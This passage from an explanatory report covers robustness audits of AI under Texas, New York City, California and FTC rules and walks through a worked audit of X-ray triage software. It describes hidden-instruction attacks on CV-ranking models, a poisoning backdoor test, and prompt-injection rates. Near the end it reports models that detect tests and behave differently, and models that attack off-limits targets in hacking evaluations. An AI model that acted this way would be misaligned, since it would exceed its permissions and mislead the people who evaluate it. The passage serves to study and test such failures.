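- an internal review, if the company also substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework

This is more generous than Colorado's defence, because a company that finds the problem by testing does not also have to follow a framework. Under the statute, compliance with a framework is a condition attached to the internal review, although DLA Piper (2025) presents it as a separate safe harbour. A company that follows NIST's profile but discovers nothing may therefore not be protected.

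The Texas defence also doesn't explicitly require a company to fix the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation by red-teaming and left it in place, though a court may well refuse to read it that way. A separate provision requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and bars the suit if the company cures the violation in that time and explains in writing how. The testing defence therefore matters mainly to companies that don't meet those conditions.

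A bigger limit on the defence is that the act's main prohibitions depend on intent. A company may not develop or deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and a worse outcome for one group does not by itself prove that intent. A red-team finding that a hiring tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men is therefore not enough to establish a violation. A company that did intend to discriminate would usually know that without red-teaming. The defence might help a company that discovers what a rogue employee or a supplier built into its system, but such cases are probably rare.

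The attorney general's power to investigate gives companies a more practical reason to test. After a consumer complaint, the office can demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of the monitoring and safeguards after deployment. A company that never tested its system would have little to send. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a company could have cured but didn't, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured.

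### New York City's compulsory audit

The Texas act overrides city rules on the use of AI, so Houston could not adopt a law like New York City's Local Law 144. Under that law, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, and the city has enforced this since 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

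The audit centres on a figure called the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the most successful group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Suppose 200 men and 160 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 48 of the women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

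US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer in the example can publish its ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although applicants may be able to sue under other laws.

The impact ratio does not measure robustness. Suppose the tool can't read CVs with two columns, and so rejects half of the applicants in each group that it would otherwise have advanced. It now advances 40 men and 24 women, so the rates fall to 0.20 and 0.15. The ratio is still 0.75, even though the tool has rejected 64 people because of their page layout. A tool that picked applicants at random would do very well in this audit, because its ratios would be close to 1 in a large enough sample.

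### What employers in New York published

The evidence on compliance is weak. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition, and outsiders can't easily check.

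Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city kept no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching. Two work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on discrimination, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

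In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Often the figures were also uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move the result. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

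$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

If all 20 applicants of unknown sex in the example above were women, the women's selection rate would be between 48/180 and 68/180. With the men's rate still at 0.40, the women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 0.94. Under the same extreme assumption that all the missing people belong to a single group, 70% of the ratios in the published audits with enough information could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants instead had the same mix as the known ones, the figure would fall to 28%.

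The audit data had problems too. The law lets an auditor pool results from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Pooling can also combine different jobs. In a Stanford study, hiring tools could pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role (reported in Dunham 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). When there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and in one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit did not measure the hiring tool.

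In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department responsible.

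The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It also has more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost about $550,000.

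### California's rules on privacy and hiring

California regulates automated decisions partly through privacy law. Its privacy agency's regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2026, require a business to carry out a risk assessment if it uses automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, or uses personal data to train such technology. The assessment must describe the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations. Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess uses that began before 2026, and the first submissions to the agency are due on 1 April 2028.

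A lender could use the assessment to record that its model becomes unreliable for applicants with short credit histories, but the regulations don't prescribe a robustness test or a pass mark.

Businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant security risk must also have a cybersecurity audit every year. The auditor must be independent but may be an employee. The first deadline depends on the company's yearly revenue:

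| Yearly revenue | First audit due |
|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 1 April 2030 |

These audits examine how well the company protects personal data through measures such as encryption, access controls and penetration testing. They would cover the risk of a hacker stealing job applicants' files, but probably not the risk of an applicant hiding instructions in a CV to make a language model rank it first, because that puts nobody's data at risk.

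California's employment rules reward testing more directly. Since 1 October 2025, a court or agency hearing a discrimination claim over an automated hiring tool can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An old or superficial test may therefore do little to help the employer. Evidence of testing may matter more now, since PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes closer attention from state regulators.

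### The FTC treats untested claims as deception

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a company must have evidence for a factual claim about its product when it makes the claim. The FTC has applied this policy to claims about accuracy, performance on new kinds of input and resistance to attack, so the policy covers claims about robustness even though the FTC does not use that word.

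IntelliVision sold face recognition software for unlocking home security systems. The company claimed that the software was among the most accurate on the market, was trained on millions of faces, showed "zero gender or racial bias" and could not be fooled by a photo or video. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company had added altered copies of the same images. In NIST's tests the software did not rank among the top hundred, and its error rates differed by race and sex. The company also lacked adequate evidence for its claim about photos and videos, which matters for a home lock because a burglar may be able to find a photo of the owner online.

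IntelliVision settled, so no court tested these allegations. The FTC made the order final in January 2025. It bars the company from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to spoofing without "competent and reliable testing". Qualified people must conduct the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. According to the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company must also document:

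- the dates, methods and results of all such tests
- the number and source of the images, and of the people in them
- any changes to the images to create other angles or lighting
- whether the tests checked for liveness, meaning that the camera sees a real person and not a picture
- any information that calls the results into question

This is close to the record a robustness auditor would want. The varied lighting and angles concern natural robustness, and the liveness tests concern adversarial robustness. The order lasts 20 years and binds only IntelliVision, but other companies can use it as a guide to the evidence the FTC expects.

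Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, added a statement in which he declined to define "bias" in an automated system. He argued that because IntelliVision had not defined the word, the company had to be able to prove its claim under every meaning a reasonable customer might give the word. The same reasoning would apply to "robust". A company that advertises a "robust" face scanner without saying what it withstands may need evidence for dim light, ageing faces and printed photos. Naming the conditions it has tested would be safer.

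### Workado's 98 percent

The FTC's case against Workado is about natural robustness. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Its customers mostly submitted marketing material, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing and was about 53% accurate on other text. X-ray software can fail in a similar way when used with an unfamiliar scanner.

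The FTC's consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That may be too harsh, because the FTC describes the 53% figure in two ways. Its press release gives it as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but its *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) gives it as the accuracy on AI-generated text that was not academic. If the second description is right, the figure doesn't measure how often the tool mistook human writing for AI text. A detector that caught 53% of AI texts and never flagged human writing would be far more useful than a coin toss. Under either description, 53% is far below the 98% Workado claimed.

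The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, allows Workado to advertise the effectiveness of its detection products only if it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It must also post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making such a claim. Each violation of a final order carries a penalty of up to $53,088. Neither the order nor the FTC's earlier policy specifies how many texts or kinds of writing a company must test. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes the standard of evidence for AI claims as still developing.

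### A hallucination rate in Texas

State attorneys general can use their own consumer protection laws in the same way. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarizes patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. These limits are equal, so they don't show how "critical" differs from "severe".

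Healthcare Dive reported that Attorney General Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and paid nothing. Rates this low are hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 outputs, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no severe errors. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, but producing a summary is much easier than having a clinician check it against the patient's record.

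Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The explanation is probably cheaper, but it leaves hospitals to judge the metrics themselves. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state can end it after one year.

### When a company makes no claims

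A company can avoid most of these cases by making no promises about performance. The FTC's power over unfair practices partly closes this gap, because it covers conduct that causes consumers substantial harm even if nobody deceived them. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid had used it to spot suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that this was unfair partly because the company had failed to test the technology's accuracy before use or to keep out poor-quality images.

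The FTC is using the same powers to investigate makers of frontier models. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. If it brings a case, it could compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with the company's own red-team results. It could also argue, as it did with Rite Aid, that weak precautions were unfair regardless of what the company had promised.

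## How is a robustness audit carried out?

A robustness auditor needs to know what a product is for, what could disturb it, how much error is tolerable and what the tests found. No official EU or US standard covers all of this for medical AI devices, so manufacturers have to assemble a procedure from the law, published checklists and ordinary statistical methods.

A hypothetical product reads chest X-rays in emergency departments in the EU and the US, and moves images with signs of a collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. The maker's engineers run the robustness tests. An auditor from outside their team approves the test plan beforehand, watches some of the tests and repeats others.

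### Intended use and limits

The maker first writes down what the software does, for which patients and on which equipment. This software handles frontal X-rays of adults from three types of scanner, and the maker wants to add a fourth. A radiologist still reads every image, so the software does not diagnose anyone. If the maker wrote only "chest X-rays", the audit would also have to cover children and portable machines.

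The consequences of an error depend on the software's intended use. If the software misses a collapsed lung, the patient stays in the ordinary queue and may wait two hours instead of ten minutes. A false alarm pushes someone else down the queue. Software that flagged every image would never miss a patient, but it would leave the order of the queue unchanged. The audit therefore has to measure missed cases, false alarms and the time saved.

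The US has a binding regulation for radiological triage software, available in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*. It requires details of the test methods, the characteristics of the data, the effect on triage, the accuracy of the algorithms and the statistical uncertainty, along with results broken down by factors that could distort them, such as disease stage and imaging equipment. In the EU, this software is almost certainly high-risk, like most diagnostic imaging software, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains.

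### From disturbances to a test plan

Next the team lists what could differ from the conditions it expected. Hospital staff know which images cause trouble, and public catalogues describe known attacks. One of these is MITRE ATLAS, which appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, recommends. The plan might look like this:

| Disturbance | Test | Limit set in advance |
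|---|---|---|
| New type of scanner | Run 2,000 images from a scanner that supplied no training data | At least 90% right |
| Noise and blur | Degrade 1,000 ordinary images at five strengths | At most 3 points below ordinary accuracy at strengths that hospitals meet |
| Missing data | Crop images, delete the patient's age or the scanner's name | No result, a visible warning and a place in the ordinary queue, every time |
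| Manipulated images | Attack the model, then try to get altered images through the hospital's network | Fewer than 1% of attempts through the network succeed, with 95% confidence |
| Poisoned training data | Plant 100 mislabelled images with a hidden mark in a copy of the training data | Data checks find at least 95 |

The auditor should ask how the engineers chose the strengths of the noise and blur. If they made the values up, the test may be far too easy, so they should first measure the noise in real hospital images. They can also use metamorphic testing, one of the techniques Tamponi and colleagues list. The tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as tilting an X-ray by two degrees, and looks for answers that change anyway. A radiologist doesn't have to label the images, so the team can test a very large number of them.

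### Metrics and thresholds

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to fix metrics and thresholds before testing, but gives no figures. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check the provider's choice. Its checklist, developed with staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 items and 488 questions for providers of hiring software. Many of the questions on Article 15 also suit other products. One is which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness, and the provider has to justify the answer.

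The maker of the triage software could start from its accuracy on the familiar scanners, say 93%, and ask emergency doctors how many extra errors would make the software not worth using. If they accept three more errors per hundred images, the minimum accuracy is 90%. Another maker could reasonably choose a different minimum, so the auditor needs to see the reasoning as well as the number.

An audit needs more than a single accuracy figure. The appliedAI Institute interprets "accuracy" in the Act as a set of quality measures that depend on the task. If only one image in ten shows a collapsed lung, software that never raises an alarm classifies 90% of the images correctly. The team therefore uses a test set in which half the images show a collapsed lung, and sets separate limits for missed patients and false alarms.

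For the new scanner, the basic measure is accuracy under shift, which is ordinary accuracy on data from changed conditions. If $f(x_i)$ is the software's answer for image $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the right answer, then for $n$ images

$$A_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

For attacks, researchers use robust accuracy, the share of cases that the model still gets right under every allowed change to the input:

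$$A_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in S(x_i)\right]$$

Here $S(x_i)$ contains the original image and all the altered versions that the tester allows, for example those in which no pixel changes by more than 1% of the brightness range. The image counts as wrong if the model misclassifies even one version among trillions. Because the original image is included, robust accuracy can never be higher than ordinary accuracy on the same images.

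The team should be careful with AUROC, a popular measure used in both of the medical studies that Tamponi and colleagues compare. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If the new scanner produces paler images and every score drops by 0.2, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But if the software raises an alarm only above 0.5, it now misses every diseased patient whose score used to lie between 0.5 and 0.7.

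### Does the software pass on the new scanner?

The software gets 1,820 of the 2,000 images from the new scanner right, or 91.0%. Another sample of 2,000 would have given a slightly different result. The usual 95% interval for a proportion $\hat{p}$ allows for this:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.910 \pm 0.0125$$

The interval runs from about 89.7% to 92.3%. The estimate is above the 90% limit, but its lower bound is not.

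The plan doesn't say whether "at least 90% right" refers to the estimate or to the lower bound, so it is unclear whether this result counts as a pass. The auditor should have noticed the ambiguity before the test. The lower bound is the better choice because the maker has to show that the software works, and it also fits the allowance for chance in Article 9. The maker might propose a one-sided bound, which guards only against overestimating the accuracy. That bound is 89.95%, which still fails, but it would appear as 90% in a report that rounds to whole percentages.

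Testing more images would show whether the software passes. If it still scored 91.0%, about 3,150 images would raise the lower bound to 90%. With 8,000 images, the interval would be about 90.4% to 91.6%, and the software would clearly pass.

However, the team must not keep adding images until the result looks good, because each extra check makes poor software more likely to pass by luck. The plan could allow one further sample of 6,000 images and use a stricter 97.5% interval for both checks. If the software got 7,280 of the 8,000 images right in total, the lower bound would be 90.3%, and it would pass.

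The interval covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't allow for several problems that can matter more:

- All the images may come from one hospital, whose patients differ from those elsewhere.
- Two images of the same patient contribute less information than images of two patients.
- If 2% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, the measured accuracy could be off by up to two points, which is more than the margin of error.
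- The comparison may change more than the scanner. In the tuberculosis study that Tamponi and colleagues describe, the Chinese images came from confirmed cases, while the American ones showed features associated with the disease. A drop in performance could come from the different labels as well as from the different population.

The FDA has cleared devices tested on smaller samples. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US rules on radiological devices, describes the test of one such device, BriefCase, a triage product for collapsed lungs. The test used 619 X-rays, 139 of them positive, and the software detected 94.2% of the positive cases, with a 95% interval of 89.9% to 97.8%.

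That may be adequate for an overall figure, but it is a weak basis for comparing scanners. If the 139 positive cases came equally from four types of scanner, each type would have about 35. Finding 33 of 35 gives a detection rate of 94%, with an interval from about 81% to 99%. A maker that wants a useful estimate for each type has to plan the size of each group separately.

### Attacks on the model

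According to Tamponi and colleagues, ISO/IEC's technical report on neural networks covers statistical, formal and empirical methods, the last of which rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Attacks are an example of an empirical method. Results from different methods can seem contradictory until one knows what each method can establish.

Suppose the team takes 500 ordinary images, of which the model gets 465 right (93%), and allows changes of up to 1% in each pixel:

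- **Statistical estimate:** random noise within this limit changes the answer for only three of the 465, so accuracy under noise is 92.4%.
- **Empirical attack:** a program that uses the model's parameters to search for the most harmful change succeeds on 90 of the 465. The other 375 withstand it, so robust accuracy is at most 75%. A better attack might break more of them.
- **Formal proof:** a verification program proves for 310 images that no allowed change can alter the right answer. Robust accuracy is therefore at least 62%. The program may have failed to prove other images that are in fact safe.

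The true robust accuracy on these images is between 62% and 75%. It can't be narrowed further because, for 65 images, the attack found no harmful change and the program found no proof that none exists. The 92.4% figure is also correct, but it measures accuracy under random noise, not under attack.

The proof covers only this version of the model, so the team would need a new one after retraining.

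A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. To check an attack, the auditor can ask the team to raise the allowed change until a pixel can take any value. The attack should then succeed almost every time, and if it doesn't, it is probably faulty. The team should also use several attack methods. The kidney cancer study that Tamponi and colleagues describe combined attacks that use the model's parameters with attacks that use only its outputs.

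To test the defenses against poisoning, the team plants 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs in a copy of the training data, each with a tiny bright square in the corner and the false label "healthy". If the data checks find 96, the software meets the plan's minimum of 95. The team then trains a model on the data with the remaining four and tests it on new images of collapsed lungs, with and without the square. If the model misses collapsed lungs much more often when the square is present, four poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor, and the minimum was too low.

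### The whole system and its fallbacks

The robust accuracy of at most 75% applies only if an attacker can get an altered image to the model. In this product, the scanner digitally signs each image, and the software rejects any image that has changed since. A red team makes 300 attempts to get altered images through the hospital's network, and none succeeds.

That doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. The calculation for a run of X-rays without a miss works here too. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the success rate $p$ is

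$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The success rate is therefore below about 1%, which just meets the limit in the plan. A handy approximation is $3/n$, here 3/300.

The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and only for attacks like those the team tried. Repeating one trick 300 times gives little more evidence than trying it once. An attacker who infected the scanner could alter images before it signs them, and the 300 attempts provide no evidence about that attack.

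To check that the plan covers the rest of the system, the auditor can compare it with a published list. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, break the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 48 smaller ones and match them with 66 verification activities. Some activities are tests, while others are controls, such as written procedures. They tried the list on a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. These are the seven activities for Article 15, with the corresponding steps for the X-ray software:

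| Activity | Scania's attack detector | X-ray triage software |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Run it on heavy simulated network traffic | Send 500 images in an hour after a simulated train crash |
| Drift detection | Watch for changes in traffic after software updates | Compare the brightness of new images with the training data |
| Fault injection | None listed | Cut the network and crash the server during use |
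| Spare components | Switch to a simpler detector based on fixed rules | Switch to a second server |
| Red-teaming | Try artificial attacks, including manipulated timing messages | Try to get altered images through the network |
| Human fallback | Ask a person to verify doubtful alarms | Leave images without a result in the radiologist's ordinary queue |
| Calibration | Report confidence intervals and allow adjustable thresholds | Compare the software's stated confidence with how often it is right |

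The list makes gaps easy to see. Scania's case has no entry for fault injection, and some of its other entries are instructions for the future rather than results. But the list has no pass marks, and red-teaming is its only Article 15 activity against attacks, although the Act names several kinds of attack. A maker could complete all seven items without testing for poisoned data. Buscemi and colleagues describe the list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

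Fallback tests should include the people who depend on the software. When the team disconnects the server, a clear warning should appear on the radiologist's screen. Without one, the radiologist may assume that no alarms means nobody is in danger. The team could stage this failure unannounced in a simulated emergency department and time how long the staff take to notice it.

Calibration matters for the same reason. Suppose the software sends an image to a person whenever its confidence is below 70%. On familiar scanners, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. On the new scanner, only 60% of such answers are right, but the software still reports 80% confidence, so it never sends those images to a person.

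Punzi and colleagues also ask which kinds of ordinary breakdown the provider has tested, how the system detects them during use, and who is accountable for repair times. If the server runs for 1,000 hours on average before it fails, and each repair takes two hours, it's out of action for about 17 hours a year. The hospital can use this estimate to decide whether it needs a second server.

The maker may be able to run some of these tests under official supervision in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting for trying out AI systems. Each EU member state should have one by August 2027, according to the European Parliament's research service. Taylor Wessing notes that the 2026 amendment widened access to sandboxes for AI in regulated products.

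### The report

For each limit, the report gives the result, the uncertainty and one of three verdicts: pass, fail or not shown. The verdict for the 2,000 images from the new scanner is "not shown", because they neither confirm nor rule out an accuracy of 90%. If the second sample changes the verdict to a pass, the report must still include the first sample. The report also lists any departures from the plan and any untested conditions, such as an infected scanner.

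The auditor should pick at least one test and rerun it from the stored data. This works only if the maker kept the exact versions of the model, the test images and the code, which is why Buscemi and colleagues include version records among their activities. The appliedAI Institute recommends experiment tracking, which records the settings and results of every run, and containers, which package software with everything it needs to run. The institute also lists containers as support for the Act's robustness requirement. Containers help software run reliably, but they do not make a model better at handling images from a new scanner.

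Some findings then go into the instructions for use, such as the accuracy on each scanner and the warning about children. If the new scanner had failed, the maker could have sold the software for the other three types while it retrained the model.

### Monitoring and triggers for retesting

After launch, hospitals report how the software performs. Suppose the maker receives the radiologists' final readings for 500 images a month from the new scanner, half of them showing a collapsed lung to match the original test. If accuracy is still 91%, the software should read about 455 images correctly, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 (the square root of 500 × 0.91 × 0.09).

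The maker has to decide how large a drop should trigger an investigation. An alarm at 442 or fewer right answers, about two standard deviations below normal, would detect a fall to 88% in roughly six months out of ten, but would also go off by chance about once every three or four years. An alarm at 435, about three standard deviations below normal, would almost never go off by chance, but would detect the same fall in only about one month in four. For a device that affects how quickly patients get help, the alarm at 442 seems worth the extra investigations.

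The readings can also be biased, because a radiologist who has seen the software's alarm may look harder for a collapsed lung or agree too readily. A second radiologist should read a small sample of the images without seeing the software's output.

A new scanner type, a software update, a change in the patients and a newly published attack are also triggers, regardless of results. Punzi and colleagues ask which automated tests a system must pass after a modification, and whether the logs record the results. They also ask what the provider stores about each warning sign, such as the input, the model version and the time. Without these details, the provider may be unable to tell why accuracy fell.

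### What changes for a language model or agent?

The steps stay the same when the product is a hiring tool built on a language model, but several tests become harder. There is often no single correct answer, so the team needs written rules for judging answers and a check that two judges apply them in the same way. Changing one word in a CV can preserve its meaning or reverse it, so the allowed changes to an input are also harder to define, and there are too many possible rewordings to test them all. Formal proofs are rarely practical for large models, so most of the evidence comes from attacks and samples.

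The same question can also produce different answers, so the team has to repeat each test. Repeats are worth less than new cases. With $m$ cases and $k$ runs of each, the number of independent results is effectively

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how alike the results for the same case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a team runs 100 CVs ten times each and $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 results are worth only about 182. An auditor who sees "1,000 tests" should ask how many different CVs there were.

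A hiring tool first extracts information from a CV, then scores it and ranks the candidates. An error in the first stage can ruin a good candidate's ranking, so the team should test each stage and the whole chain. Punzi and colleagues also ask about "white-fonting", in which a candidate hides white text on a white page. To test for this, the team could take 200 low-ranked CVs, add a hidden instruction to praise the candidate, and count how many reach the shortlist.

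Many providers use another company's model and can't inspect it. Punzi and colleagues point out that the AI Act entitles these providers to only part of the technical information available to the authorities. A provider can ask for more in its contract, but a small firm has little power to insist. It can still keep using the same version of the model until it has rerun its own tests on an update. The 488 questions don't solve this problem, and their value in real audits is still unproven because Punzi and colleagues leave an empirical evaluation to future work.

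Public benchmarks can supply some early evidence. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the Act into technical requirements for language models and tested 12 models against them. Smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety. The 12 models are now out of date, and Guldimann and colleagues found some of the available benchmarks simplistic. Benchmarks also test only the model, so a good score would not show that the hiring tool ignores hidden text.

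An AI agent's errors can compound over a long chain of actions. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, its chance of completing a 20-step task is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The team should measure finished tasks as well as single steps. It should also check for side effects, because an agent can book the right interview but also delete someone's calendar. The team should run tests with hostile instructions in a sealed environment, with an independent record of every action.

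### Which rules call for which evidence

The maker of the X-ray software can use most of its evidence in both markets if it files it by subject and adds references to each law. This would also save work if the law changes. Taylor Wessing describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices and limit the role of the AI Act. The European Parliament is due to vote on the reform of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

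In the table, "recommended" marks guidance that does not bind the maker. The entries for OMB's memoranda apply when a federal hospital buys or uses the software.

| Evidence | EU AI Act | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Articles 9 and 13, Annex IV | FDA 510(k) review |
| List of disturbances and their risks | Article 9 | FDA draft guidance of 2025 (recommended) |
| Metrics and limits dated before the tests | Article 9 | FDA change control plan, for planned updates |
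| Accuracy for each scanner, with intervals | Articles 13 and 15(1), (3) and (4), Annex IV | FDA regulation on triage software; OMB M-25-21 |
| Attack and poisoning tests | Article 15(5), Annex IV | FDA draft guidance (recommended); federal statute on device cybersecurity, for the plan to find and fix vulnerabilities |
| Fallback tests | Article 15(4) | OMB M-25-21, where practicable |
| Test reports and logs | Annex IV, Article 18 | FDA regulation on triage software, for methods and results; OMB M-25-22 |
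| Monitoring plan and results | Article 72, Annex IV | FDA draft guidance (recommended); OMB M-25-21 |
| Retests after a change | Articles 9 and 43, Annex IV | FDA change control plan, or a new submission for a significant change |

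## How much does a passed audit prove?

A passed audit is only moderate evidence that a system is robust. It suggests that the failures tested for are less likely, but testers can't try every disturbance, and attackers look for the ones that testers missed. The newest language models are also harder to audit, because they often detect tests and may behave differently during them.

How much a pass should reassure a buyer depends on how often the audit catches fragile systems. Suppose 30% of hiring tools are fragile, and an audit fails 60% of the fragile tools and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. The share of fragile tools among those that pass is then

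$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 0.15$$

Passing the audit halves the risk that a tool is fragile, from 30% to 15%. If the audit caught 95% of fragile tools, the risk would fall to about 2%.

Auditors rarely know their own detection rate, because they don't hear about most of the flaws they miss. Researchers can measure it by building models with a known flaw and checking whether a test finds it. They have used these "model organisms" to study hidden objectives, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes. An audit firm could measure its own rate by mixing a few deliberately flawed models into its ordinary work.

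### Attackers who adapt

Defences that withstand a fixed set of attacks often fail against an attacker who has studied them. When US government testers wrote new attacks for one AI agent, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. For the fixed test, OpenAI used programs to write prompts that would get past its earlier models. It expected those models to do worse on these prompts, and they did, so part of Astra's lead may come from facing attacks designed for its predecessors. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used to generate training data, to test whether Astra's robustness carries over to an unfamiliar attacker. In the second test, the attackers adjust their approach based on the model's answers,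 and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

Results also depend on how testers count attempts. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are attacks that hide instructions in a web page or document. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, tried 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. That is much closer to the 0.21% that succeeded in OpenAI's tests, although the two tests used different attacks.

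Changing the test scenario can matter more than adding attempts. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting but off-limits target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a simulated hacking challenge in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. An auditor who had seen only OpenAI's test would have reported no attacks by Astra. OpenAI warns that a zero in its test does not show that Astra will respect every boundary elsewhere.

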